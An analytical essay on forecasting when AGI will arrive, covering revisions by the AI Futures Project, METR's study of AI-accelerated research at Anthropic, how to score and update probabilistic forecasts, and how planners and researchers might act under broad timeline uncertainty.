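The team, the AI Futures Project, replaced the model in December 2025. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese technology editor 一色, reports that the new model gave representative dates of May 2031 for an AI that automates coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, roughly four years later than before. He attributes the later dates to limits on electricity, data centres and chips that the old model had left out. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that by February 2026, when progress had been slower than the scenario assumed, its authors expected AGI between 2029 and 2032.

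In November the team's forecasts returned to 2027. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying that his median for a "superhuman AI researcher", which can take over AI research, had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Everyone on the team thought such a system would probably arrive that year unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Kokotajlo's distribution from March is therefore out of date, since it gave AI at the level of top experts only a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

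With a first-year chance of 1/300, Davidson's formula gives AGI about a 0.3% chance of arriving in the next year. To raise that to between 35% and 65%, a forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 200 to 700.

### The evidence from inside the companies

The biggest single reason for the change was METR's 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

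Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers can't tell whether they would have reached the same ones.

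Even if the estimate is right, doubling the pace would not bring the date forward to 2027. In November 2026, the middle of 2030 was about three and a half years away. At twice the pace, the same work would take just under two years and finish in the second half of 2028. Lifland's earlier median had probably already allowed for some acceleration, which would make the effect smaller. To reach 2027, he has to expect the pace to keep rising or decide that less work remains than he had thought.

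People with short and long timelines disagree mainly about whether the pace can keep rising. Erdil, whose median forecast for the automation of remote work is 2045, doubts that AI could speed up its own development much, because research needs experiments and experiments need computing power. Suppose a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run. If all the other work became 12 times as fast, the whole project would be only 1.8 times as fast, and speeding up that work further could never more than double the project's original speed.

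Anthropic's numbers happen to fit this example. Employees who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, while overall progress had only about doubled. But the employees were judging their own productivity. They were also using a very recent model, whereas the progress figure covers a whole year, so the newest model's effect may not have reached the benchmarks yet. METR looked for serious bottlenecks and found no evidence of any.

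Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the most direct argument against the short dates. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI, and argues that the real research tasks AI can complete are far shorter than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would suggest. The gap was also growing between June and October 2026, as OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly than either projection.

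If Naam is right, messiness slows the trend itself rather than delaying it by a fixed number of doublings. If the horizon on real work doubles every eight months instead of every four, seven doublings take almost five years instead of just over two, and the difference grows with every further doubling. But four months of data is little to estimate a trend from, and people may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of its progress.

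Naam's data also come from different companies than METR's. He uses little or nothing from Anthropic because it has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. AI may have been speeding up research more at Anthropic than elsewhere, or Anthropic's benchmark scores may have been rising faster than its systems' usefulness in real work. If Anthropic published the same internal measurements as OpenAI, forecasters could begin to tell which is true.

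## Testing a forecast before AGI arrives

No one can grade a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast's deadline passes. In the meantime, readers can check whether a forecaster revises her probabilities consistently and how accurate her shorter-term forecasts have been. Both checks depend on how people grade probabilities.

### Scoring a single forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability p that someone gave an event and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

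(p − o)².

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Written as a penalty, so that lower is again better, it is

−ln(probability given to the actual outcome).

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by a certain year and another gives it 20%.

| Outcome | Brier, 90% forecast | Brier, 20% forecast | Log penalty, 90% forecast | Log penalty, 20% forecast |
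|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI by that year | 0.81 | 0.04 | 2.30 | 0.22 |
| AGI by that year | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 1.61 |

Both scoring rules are proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. If someone believes the probability is q but states p, her expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The probability a forecaster states affects only the first term, which is zero when she states what she believes (p = q). If she believes 20% but announces 90% to get attention, she should expect her score to be 0.49 worse than if she had announced 20%.

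The rules differ most in how they treat near-certainty. If AGI doesn't arrive, a forecaster who gave it a 99.9% chance has almost the same Brier score as one who gave it 99% (0.998 against 0.980), but a log penalty of 6.9 against 4.6. A forecast of 100% would get an infinite log penalty. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, which ranks AI systems by how well they predict future events, uses a score based on the logarithmic rule.

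### Why one event is not enough

If a year passes without AGI, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance of arriving that year has clearly beaten one who gave it 90%. The outcome was eight times as probable under her forecast (80%) as under his (10%), so it is fairly good evidence that her number was closer. But it is poor evidence that 20% was right, because a forecast of 2% would have scored better still, and the outcome was only 1.2 times as probable under that forecast (98%) as under hers.

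The outcome also can't show whether either forecaster is well calibrated. Perfectly calibrated forecasters assign probabilities that match how often events happen, so one in ten of their 90% forecasts should fail. Out of a hundred independent 90% forecasts, they would usually get 84 to 96 right, so getting only 70 right would show poor calibration.

Splitting an AGI forecast into yearly questions doesn't solve this. Kokotajlo's distribution gives one probability for AGI by the end of 2027, another for 2028 and so on, but a single arrival date determines the answer to every question.

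When forecasters have hundreds of outcomes, they can measure and correct poor calibration. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes how analysts did this for AI systems that answer forecasting questions. They fitted a curve relating the systems' probabilities to how often the events happened, then used it to adjust the forecasts. This improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

AGI forecasters have to guess how much to adjust their forecasts for overconfidence. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead predicted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their model gave this a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were too confident and cut them to 60% and 80%.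 His caution was sensible, but he had no set of resolved forecasts to show whether he should have cut them by ten points, thirty or not at all.

### When a deadline passes

A forecaster's median date should usually move later as time passes without AGI arriving, though people often treat such a change as an embarrassment.

Kokotajlo's distribution from March 2026 gave AGI a 28% chance by January 2029 and 63% by January 2033, with a median of 2030. (He now expects it sooner, but the old numbers make a good example.) Suppose January 2029 comes without AGI and he has learned nothing else that bears on the date. He has to remove the 28% that he had assigned to earlier dates and scale up the rest:

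F(t, given no AGI by s) = [F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)].

His probability of AGI by January 2033 becomes 35/72, or 49%, so his new median is early 2033. That is about three years later than before, though his view hasn't changed. If he still gave 2030 as his median in January 2029, he would have become more confident that AGI was close.

His uncertainty needn't shrink either. When a reader asked whether another year of data should make the arrival date of an automated coder more certain, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average. But uncertainty could easily grow if the dates moved later, because the probability would be spread over more years.

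*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) will soon face a deadline of this kind. A note added seven months after publication explains that 2027 had been the forecasters' most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. If 2027 passes without AGI, they will have been wrong about the most likely year, but they had considered that outcome more likely than not.

The probability of AGI by a fixed year follows a different rule. A consistent forecaster's probability today is the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Kokotajlo gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029 and a 63% chance of arriving by January 2033. His probability for January 2033 would rise to 100% if AGI arrived by January 2029 and fall to about 49% if it didn't. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by 28% and 72%, is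 63%.

The 63% should therefore fall slowly for as long as AGI fails to arrive, and a drop to 49% doesn't show that the forecaster made a mistake. It would be a mistake for forecasters to hold a probability that they already expect to revise in a particular direction.

### What a run of revisions can show

Published revisions allow a limited test of this. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later during 2025, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the team's previous model had. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The August dates were slightly earlier again, and the November dates were much earlier.

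One would expect movement in both directions from forecasters who use new evidence properly, but also from people who overreact to every new result. All three moves in 2026 were towards earlier dates but, as with the researcher surveys, three moves are too few to show a bias.

The November change is also too small to show inconsistency. In March, Kokotajlo's probability for expert-level AI by the end of 2027 was between 10% and 27%. In November, the team gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Suppose a consistent forecaster starts at 20%. The event should happen in 20% of all cases and in half of the cases where she later reaches 50%, so she can reach 50% up to 40% of the time. Even a rise from 10% to 65% could happen about 15% of the time.

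The better objection is that the forecasters should have seen the change coming. thezvi thinks many people who moved their dates after METR's study of Anthropic were correcting an earlier failure to update, because the companies had already described their internal pace of development. But Kokotajlo's own model suggests he was surprised. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's report implies AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in the most aggressive version of their model.

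This is a serious failure of a near-term prediction. Kokotajlo had gained confidence from the August forecast because three ways of predicting when an automated coder would arrive, based on task length, revenue and programmers' productivity, produced almost the same date. But he and his colleagues had chosen the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says they may have unconsciously picked values that fitted their existing views. Alternatively, the model may have been right and METR's estimate too high, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3.

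### Milestones from the researcher surveys

Events that have already happened give a larger test. The 2016 AI Impacts survey also asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Alexander compared the median predicted dates with what had happened in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted six predictions that were too early and six that were too late. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, which he judged exactly right. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI still hadn't beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*.

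The 2022 survey asked a similar group the same questions, and their forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than these respondents expected and none came later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, an AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the respondents' median date for that level of play was 2027. Alexander acknowledges that such questions might have confused people, so he looked separately at five milestones that ChatGPT met three months after the survey. The respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

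He suspects that many researchers chose a length of time that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the year. If "about six years" is the standard answer and the event happens in 2023, people who gave that answer in 2016 will seem accurate, while people who gave it in 2022 will seem far off. The figures he reproduces support this. The median date was exactly ten years away for 15 of the 32 milestones in 2016, and exactly five years away for 16 of them in 2022.

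The even split in 2016 also depended partly on when Alexander graded the predictions. All six milestones that came early had a predicted date of 2026. When he graded them, a milestone predicted for 2026 could have come early but not late. The balance was therefore bound to change as more deadlines passed, though it could have moved in either direction.

The 2022 respondents predicted the order of milestones no better than their dates. The correlation between the expected order and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. This makes it hard to date AGI by listing the abilities AI still lacks, because the ability that looks hardest may arrive before one that looks easy.

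### Tournaments, panels and yearly predictions

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also included shorter-term questions and rewarded participants for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades the tournament's 169 participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

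Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models scored much higher than participants expected on MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The superforecasters were further off. They gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, while the experts gave 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the results.

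Neither percentage proves poor calibration by itself. If a question has ten possible score ranges and no one has much idea which is right, even an excellent forecaster will give the correct range a low probability. The comparison between the groups is more useful, as is the fact that the errors on all three tests were in the same direction. But all three tests measured language models over the same few years, so together they are closer to one independent observation than to three.

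The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel seems to have repeated the mistake. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the panel's predictions for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After later results, including one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The benchmark keeps adding new contest problems, though, so a score on one set isn't strictly comparable with a forecast made about another.

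Forecasts for 2025 overestimated progress on at least one well-known benchmark. Respondents to a forecasting survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix faults in real software, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. But the same respondents predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. Readers therefore can't correct AI forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

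AI may also be harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule by 1.25 points across all the questions but by only 0.88 on the AI questions. He notes that the AI questions may just have been harder.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has the longest series of one-year predictions. It graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. It is hard to say whether this is good, because the calculation includes no probabilities to show how bold each prediction was. A rate of 48% would be impressive for bold predictions but poor for safe ones.

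### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes a detailed future scenario that people can check month by month. The method is to compare the actual pace of progress with the scenario's, then move the remaining dates earlier or later to match. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted.

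| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Growth in METR's 80% time horizon | pace of 1 | 1.04 or 0.66 |

The last row has two results because the team published a graph with an error. Progress was slightly ahead of the trajectory its model actually implied, but well behind the one shown in the graph.

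The overall figure also depended on how the team combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, and the team didn't want that subject to dominate the result.

The scenario appeared in April 2025 and described AI research speeding up throughout 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by the 65% grade gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team preferred mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expected slower growth in computing power and staff.

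This calculation assumes that everything moves at the same speed, which the separate grades don't support. The grade for how much AI was speeding up software research was only 17%. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up. The 17% is therefore a misleading measure of how fast the speed-up had grown since then.

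In August the team graded the scenario again and found events moving at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. It settled on 75%, which implied an automated coder in mid-2027. At 60% the date would have been early 2028. But the team had removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which it had predicted badly, so the rise from 65% to 75% is weak evidence that progress had sped up. The team also recorded some clear misses. For example, the scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, and there was no sign of that.

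Outsiders have also graded the scenario. *AI 2027 Tracker*, posted in April, divided it into 53 predictions and found 27 (51%) confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, 13 were still "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. Counting only the 31 with a clear verdict gives a success rate of 87%. Both percentages are correct, so a reader needs to know how the undecided cases were treated.

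The two most recent comparisons, both from November, disagree. Lifland and his colleagues calculate that if METR is right, AI's contribution to the speed of research is five months ahead of the scenario, but in the OpenAI data that Naam uses, it is far behind. The speed-up of research had looked like one of the scenario's worst predictions in February, yet by November it was the basis for saying that the scenario had been too slow. A single figure for the scenario's accuracy, whether 65% or 75%, can therefore go out of date quickly.

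### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

A forecaster who accurately predicts next year's benchmark scores has shown that she understands how fast those scores rise, but the prediction doesn't test her view of what score would amount to AGI.

Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025 than people who expected it later. But it points out that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect HLMI late because she thinks benchmarks are weak evidence about it. Epoch AI considers this view of benchmarks a crucial difference between Lifland and the founders of Mechanize, who expect AGI later than he does. If both sides forecast the same scores, a year of accurate predictions would not help settle who is right about AGI.

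A useful test is one where people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late predict different results. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reported a small study that asked experts and superforecasters which results would change their minds about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would hardly change their minds, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects would be stronger evidence, but even then the median probability of a threefold acceleration would be only 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters.

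There is little direct evidence on the accuracy of decades-long forecasts. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* acknowledges. In 2023 Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who coined the term "superforecaster", and his colleagues published a rare long-range test. They examined judgements made in 1988 and 1997 about the risk of nuclear proliferation and border changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on borders, where specialists had no advantage at short range.

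If the same pattern holds for AI, the experts' better results in the 2022 tournament are a modest reason to give their long-range views more weight than those of superforecasters. But Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly. Most borders don't move in 25 years, so a forecaster can do well by predicting little change. AI has changed a great deal within five years, and no one has a comparable set of old, resolved forecasts for a technology at this stage.

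Poor short-range results are more informative than good ones. If a forecaster bases her dates on a trend and the trend breaks, she loses her reason for them. If the trend continues, she keeps that reason but still needs to show that the trend leads to AGI.

### A checklist for a published date

The November forecast from Lifland and his colleagues is more detailed than most, so it shows what each of these questions can turn up.

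1. What exactly has to happen, and who will decide whether it has? Their main event is a "superhuman AI researcher", which exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so people will have to judge from indirect signs. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies pause in 2027, nobody will be able to say that it failed. Before August, the team had not settled whether its forecasts made this assumption.

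2. Does the forecaster give a full distribution? The November headline says that an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI by AI, will happen in 2027 "after all". The probabilities in the text are much less definite. A reader should look for the dates with 10%, 50% and 90% probability, and for the chance that the event never happens.

3. Is there a model that other people can run? The AI Futures Project publishes its model with adjustable inputs, so a critic can say which input is wrong. When a chief executive names a year without a calculation, there is nothing to check except the year.

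4. How far does the date move when the inputs change? The team's methods gave median or central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. That is a narrow range, but several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so an error there would move them together. The rebuilt model of December 2025 gave much later dates largely because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. METR's later estimate suggests that this was the assumption to worry about.

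5. Which nearer predictions could fail? Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but asks for a more precise one and for intermediate predictions that would come due first. It puts the chance of Anthropic's prediction coming true at about 6%. A forecaster who expects AGI in two years should be able to name something surprising that will happen in six months.

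6. How has the forecast changed, and why? Readers should look for dated revisions with reasons, and separate new evidence from second thoughts. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked more closely at his own numbers and found that this wasn't accurate. He added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". When a median can move because its author thought about it for another hour, a difference of a year between two forecasters means very little.

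7. What does the forecaster, or the source of the evidence, stand to gain? AI companies can attract investment with early dates. Lifland and his colleagues want governments and companies to slow AI down, and an early date makes that case more urgent. Their main evidence came from METR's study of Anthropic, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. An interest doesn't make a forecast wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to the parts that someone without that interest has been able to check.

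## Planning when the date is unknown

A forecast can do well on all of these questions and still give a range of decades for AGI's arrival. Governments, research funders and people choosing careers have to make decisions anyway, and a plan that suits an arrival in 2028 may be useless if AGI arrives in 2045.

### The case for a wide distribution

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. One reason is that well-informed people continue to disagree. They come from different fields and bring different evidence and rules of thumb, so he doubts that any one person is well placed to judge all of it.

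His other reason is that the leading forecasters are very unsure. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, gave an 80% interval spanning more than twenty years in March 2026. In 2023 he, Cotra and Erdil each gave a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but the three curves had the same shape and overlapped a lot. Ord thinks averaging them is a reasonable approach.

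An average of several distributions is wide for two reasons, which a standard formula separates:

total variance = average variance within the forecasts + variance between their means.

Suppose three forecasters have means of 2030, 2040 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The combined variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 100 from each forecaster's own uncertainty plus 67 from the differences between their means, so the combined standard deviation is about 13 years. If each forecaster had been certain of a single date, it would have been only about 8 years. In this example, most of the spread comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty, and their disagreement adds about 3 years.

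Ord's own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. It is for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this event because many plans need to produce results before it happens.

The disagreement is a good reason to avoid a narrow range, but it doesn't show where the middle of the range should be. Someone could accept all of Ord's argument and have a wide distribution centred on 2032 or on 2060. The argument is also weaker for a forecaster who has seen evidence that the others haven't. METR's staff, for example, saw material at Anthropic that they could not publish, so they have less reason than an outsider to move towards the average view.

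### Common mistakes in using a forecast

In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord listed 14 mistakes people make about AGI dates. They include mistakes in how forecasters arrive at a date, such as assuming that the current benchmark is the last one AI will need to pass, and mistakes in what people do with the forecast.

Ord warns against confusing when AGI could arrive with when it will. He can't rule out transformative AI within nine months, for example, but he doesn't think it is likely. He also warns against remembering a forecast's central date but forgetting the range around it, dismissing experts who disagree, and comparing forecasts that use the same word for different events.

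Ord also thinks politicians often treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. A minister who hears that experts find both 2028 and 2045 credible may plan for whichever is more convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but who does nothing because the experts also think it may not erupt.

A sensible mayor would prepare for both possibilities. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, too soon to build defences. But if the eruption is ten years away, the town has time to build earthworks to divert the lava, and would waste that time by planning only for evacuation.

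Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear. He expects it to last until transformative AI is almost here, when governments will have time only for crude measures. The disputes in 2026 over whether AGI already existed support his expectation.

But the warning applies more to some decisions than to others, depending on how long the response takes compared with how much notice there is likely to be. A government that needs five years to negotiate a treaty loses a great deal by waiting for better evidence, while a funder that can move its money within a month loses very little and may learn something useful in the meantime.

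### Projects that pay off slowly

People who expect AGI soon often avoid projects that take years, such as founding a research field, completing a PhD or working up to a senior post in government. Ord thinks people working to make advanced AI go well probably undervalue such projects.

His example is a book, which he thinks takes about five years from the first plan to having a real influence. In the earlier notation, a project that takes L years keeps a share of its value equal to

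1 − F(L).

Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A project that takes 12 years, the wait until his median date, keeps half. It is still worth choosing if it would do more than twice as much good as the best immediate alternative if AI didn't arrive first.

The 80% is slightly too high because it assumes that the book does all its good as soon as it becomes influential. If the benefits were instead spread evenly over the following ten years and stopped when transformative AI arrived, a smooth curve drawn through Ord's figures gives nearly 60%. Many projects could still be worthwhile despite this larger loss. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce benefits, it will remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI, because the best option is often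 several times better than the next.

Ord gives examples from his own circle. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to establish AI governance as a field, and hundreds of people now work in it. These examples show how much such projects can achieve, but not how often they succeed, because Ord chose ones that had succeeded.

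One of the 14 mistakes is to choose the plan that minimises regret. An author whose book comes out too late will feel foolish, and Ord accepts a one in five chance of that. But feeling foolish doesn't mean that writing the book was a bad decision, any more than a house never burning down means that insuring it was a mistake.

A later date also changes the conditions a plan has to work in. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies may be different and the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections. American limits on chip exports to China may be useful if AI arrives soon, but by 2035 they could have given China 13 years of extra incentive to build its own chip industry. Ord therefore advises people to be less keen on plans that depend on who holds power today, and to avoid statements that will discredit them if AI comes late.

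### The case for concentrating on early arrival

In a comment on the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, who is on the technical staff at Redwood Research, agreed with Ord's main point about broad distributions but drew a different conclusion. He thinks most people should still focus on early arrival.

His main reason is that work aimed at early arrival does more good if AGI comes early, because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and because it is easier to plan for a world that closely resembles the present one. He also thinks early arrival is more dangerous, so most kinds of safety work can achieve more.

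A simple calculation shows what his view requires. Let q be the chance that AGI arrives early. Suppose one kind of work does an amount of good a if AGI is early and nothing otherwise, while another does b if AGI is late and nothing otherwise. Their expected values are qa and (1 − q)b, so the first is better when

a / b > (1 − q) / q.

If the chance of AGI within five years is 20%, work that helps only in that case must do more than four times as much good as work that helps only if AGI takes longer (0.8 / 0.2 = 4) to have the higher expected value. The table applies the same formula to other probabilities.

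| Forecast | Chance of early arrival | Times as much good early-only work must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, within 3 years | 10% | 9 |
| Ord, within 5 years | 20% | 4 |
| Greenblatt, within 2.5 years | 25% | 3 |
| Greenblatt, within 5 years | 50% | 1 |

Greenblatt and Ord are forecasting different events, since Greenblatt means the full automation of AI research, which would probably come before the changes Ord has in mind. Still, the last row shows that much of their disagreement is about probability. Someone who thinks early arrival is as likely as not needs a to be only slightly larger than b to agree with Greenblatt, while someone who gives it Ord's 20% needs a to be much larger.

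Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AGI comes late. If it keeps a share s of its value in that case, the condition becomes

a / b > (1 − q) / [q + (1 − q)s].

If q is 20% and the work keeps a quarter of its value, it has to do twice as much good instead of four times as much. If it keeps three-quarters, it needs no advantage at all. Some carry-over seems likely, because developing a safety technique in a hurry for the systems of 2027 might well train researchers who go on to solve later problems.

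But s can also be negative. Another reader objected that AI companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify advancing the technology themselves, arguing that a careful company should be in front. If work aimed at early arrival does a tenth as much harm when AGI is late as it does good when AGI is early, the requirement rises from four times to almost seven.

These formulas tell one more person where to go, not how everyone should divide their effort. The first people to work on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the thousandth. Suppose that each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, a for early arrival and b for late. The best share of effort to spend on early arrival is then

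qa / [qa + (1 − q)b].

With q at 20%, early arrival gets a fifth of the effort if a equals b, a third if a is twice b, and half if a is four times b. A community should therefore put some effort into both early and late arrival, whether a is much less or much more than four times b. Ord also favours this kind of portfolio, in which individuals specialise instead of each preparing for every date.

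### Whether early work really achieves more

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) questions whether short timelines offer more leverage than long ones. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date gives safety researchers more time to recruit, raise money and understand the problem. But governments and other funders would also have longer to act, which may leave less risk for any one person to reduce.

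The note also includes estimates of how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a handful of people then seize control, or if a war or an engineered pandemic follows. The two authors each estimated four probabilities for every date, covering extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, the values of those in charge, and failures to reflect or cooperate, then multiplied them to get a relative value for the future.

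One author put the value at 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other put it at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. On these figures, to do as much good by working on early arrival, someone has to reduce the risk of takeover by 29% or 54% more than she could in the 2035 case, depending on the author. The two sets of figures differ by a factor of three to five, mainly because the authors disagree about how likely people with good enough values are to be in charge. Both warn that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so the percentages are best read as an illustration.

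The 29% and 54% figures don't account for how likely each date is. If a funder thinks AGI is twice as likely to arrive around 2035 as by the end of 2027, the requirement becomes 2.6 or 3.1 times as much risk reduction.

Forethought concludes that the best date to plan for depends on the work. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably do the most good by preparing for AGI to arrive early, since there would then be no time to train anyone else. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because new projects need years before they can use large sums well. For work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, Forethought tentatively favours dates around 2045. Greenblatt says the objection he finds most persuasive is based on this last kind of work, but he doubts that such work should take up much of the total effort or that it achieves more when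 AGI is late.

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney agrees with Ord about broad distributions but thinks the arguments for early dates are slightly stronger. As a compromise, he suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's distribution. In Ord's distribution, that is about 2033, five years before the median. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and thinks people in AI companies and key government jobs should plan for earlier dates than school pupils should. The rule is easy to apply, but a plan aimed at 2033 may fail completely if AGI arrives in 2029, the problem a portfolio is meant to solve.

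### Scenarios and triggers for review

This arithmetic requires a probability, and some people think no number is warranted. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend relying much less on numbers and using forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, as military planners do. Planners can prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, as long as the war is plausible, would matter a great deal and would require preparation.

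This is enough to start planning, but not to decide how much to spend on each scenario. A government that can fund only one of two programmes still has to judge, at least roughly, which scenario is more likely.

Some spending is easier to justify because it is useful whenever AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues' examples include technical staff in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international cooperation. Other measures make sense only for some dates. It is reasonable to bring in strict safety rules next year if AGI is near, or to wait and see what happens to jobs if it isn't.

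People often defend preparing for early AGI by saying that too little preparation would be far worse than too much. The review accepts that a dangerous system without safeguards could do severe harm, but notes that this argument could justify almost any amount of spending. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage useful research, and the inventions lost as a result can't be counted.

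The review also recommends that planners name in advance the developments that would make them reconsider. Its examples include AI completing several-week software projects without help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, officials who had assumed a late date would need to revisit that assumption.

Different policies should depend on different evidence. Security policy should depend on what a system can do before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Governments can adjust help for workers in response to measured changes in jobs and wages, but they have to build the programmes beforehand. Sarma and colleagues think support for research should continue whatever the forecasts show, since stopping and starting wastes money.

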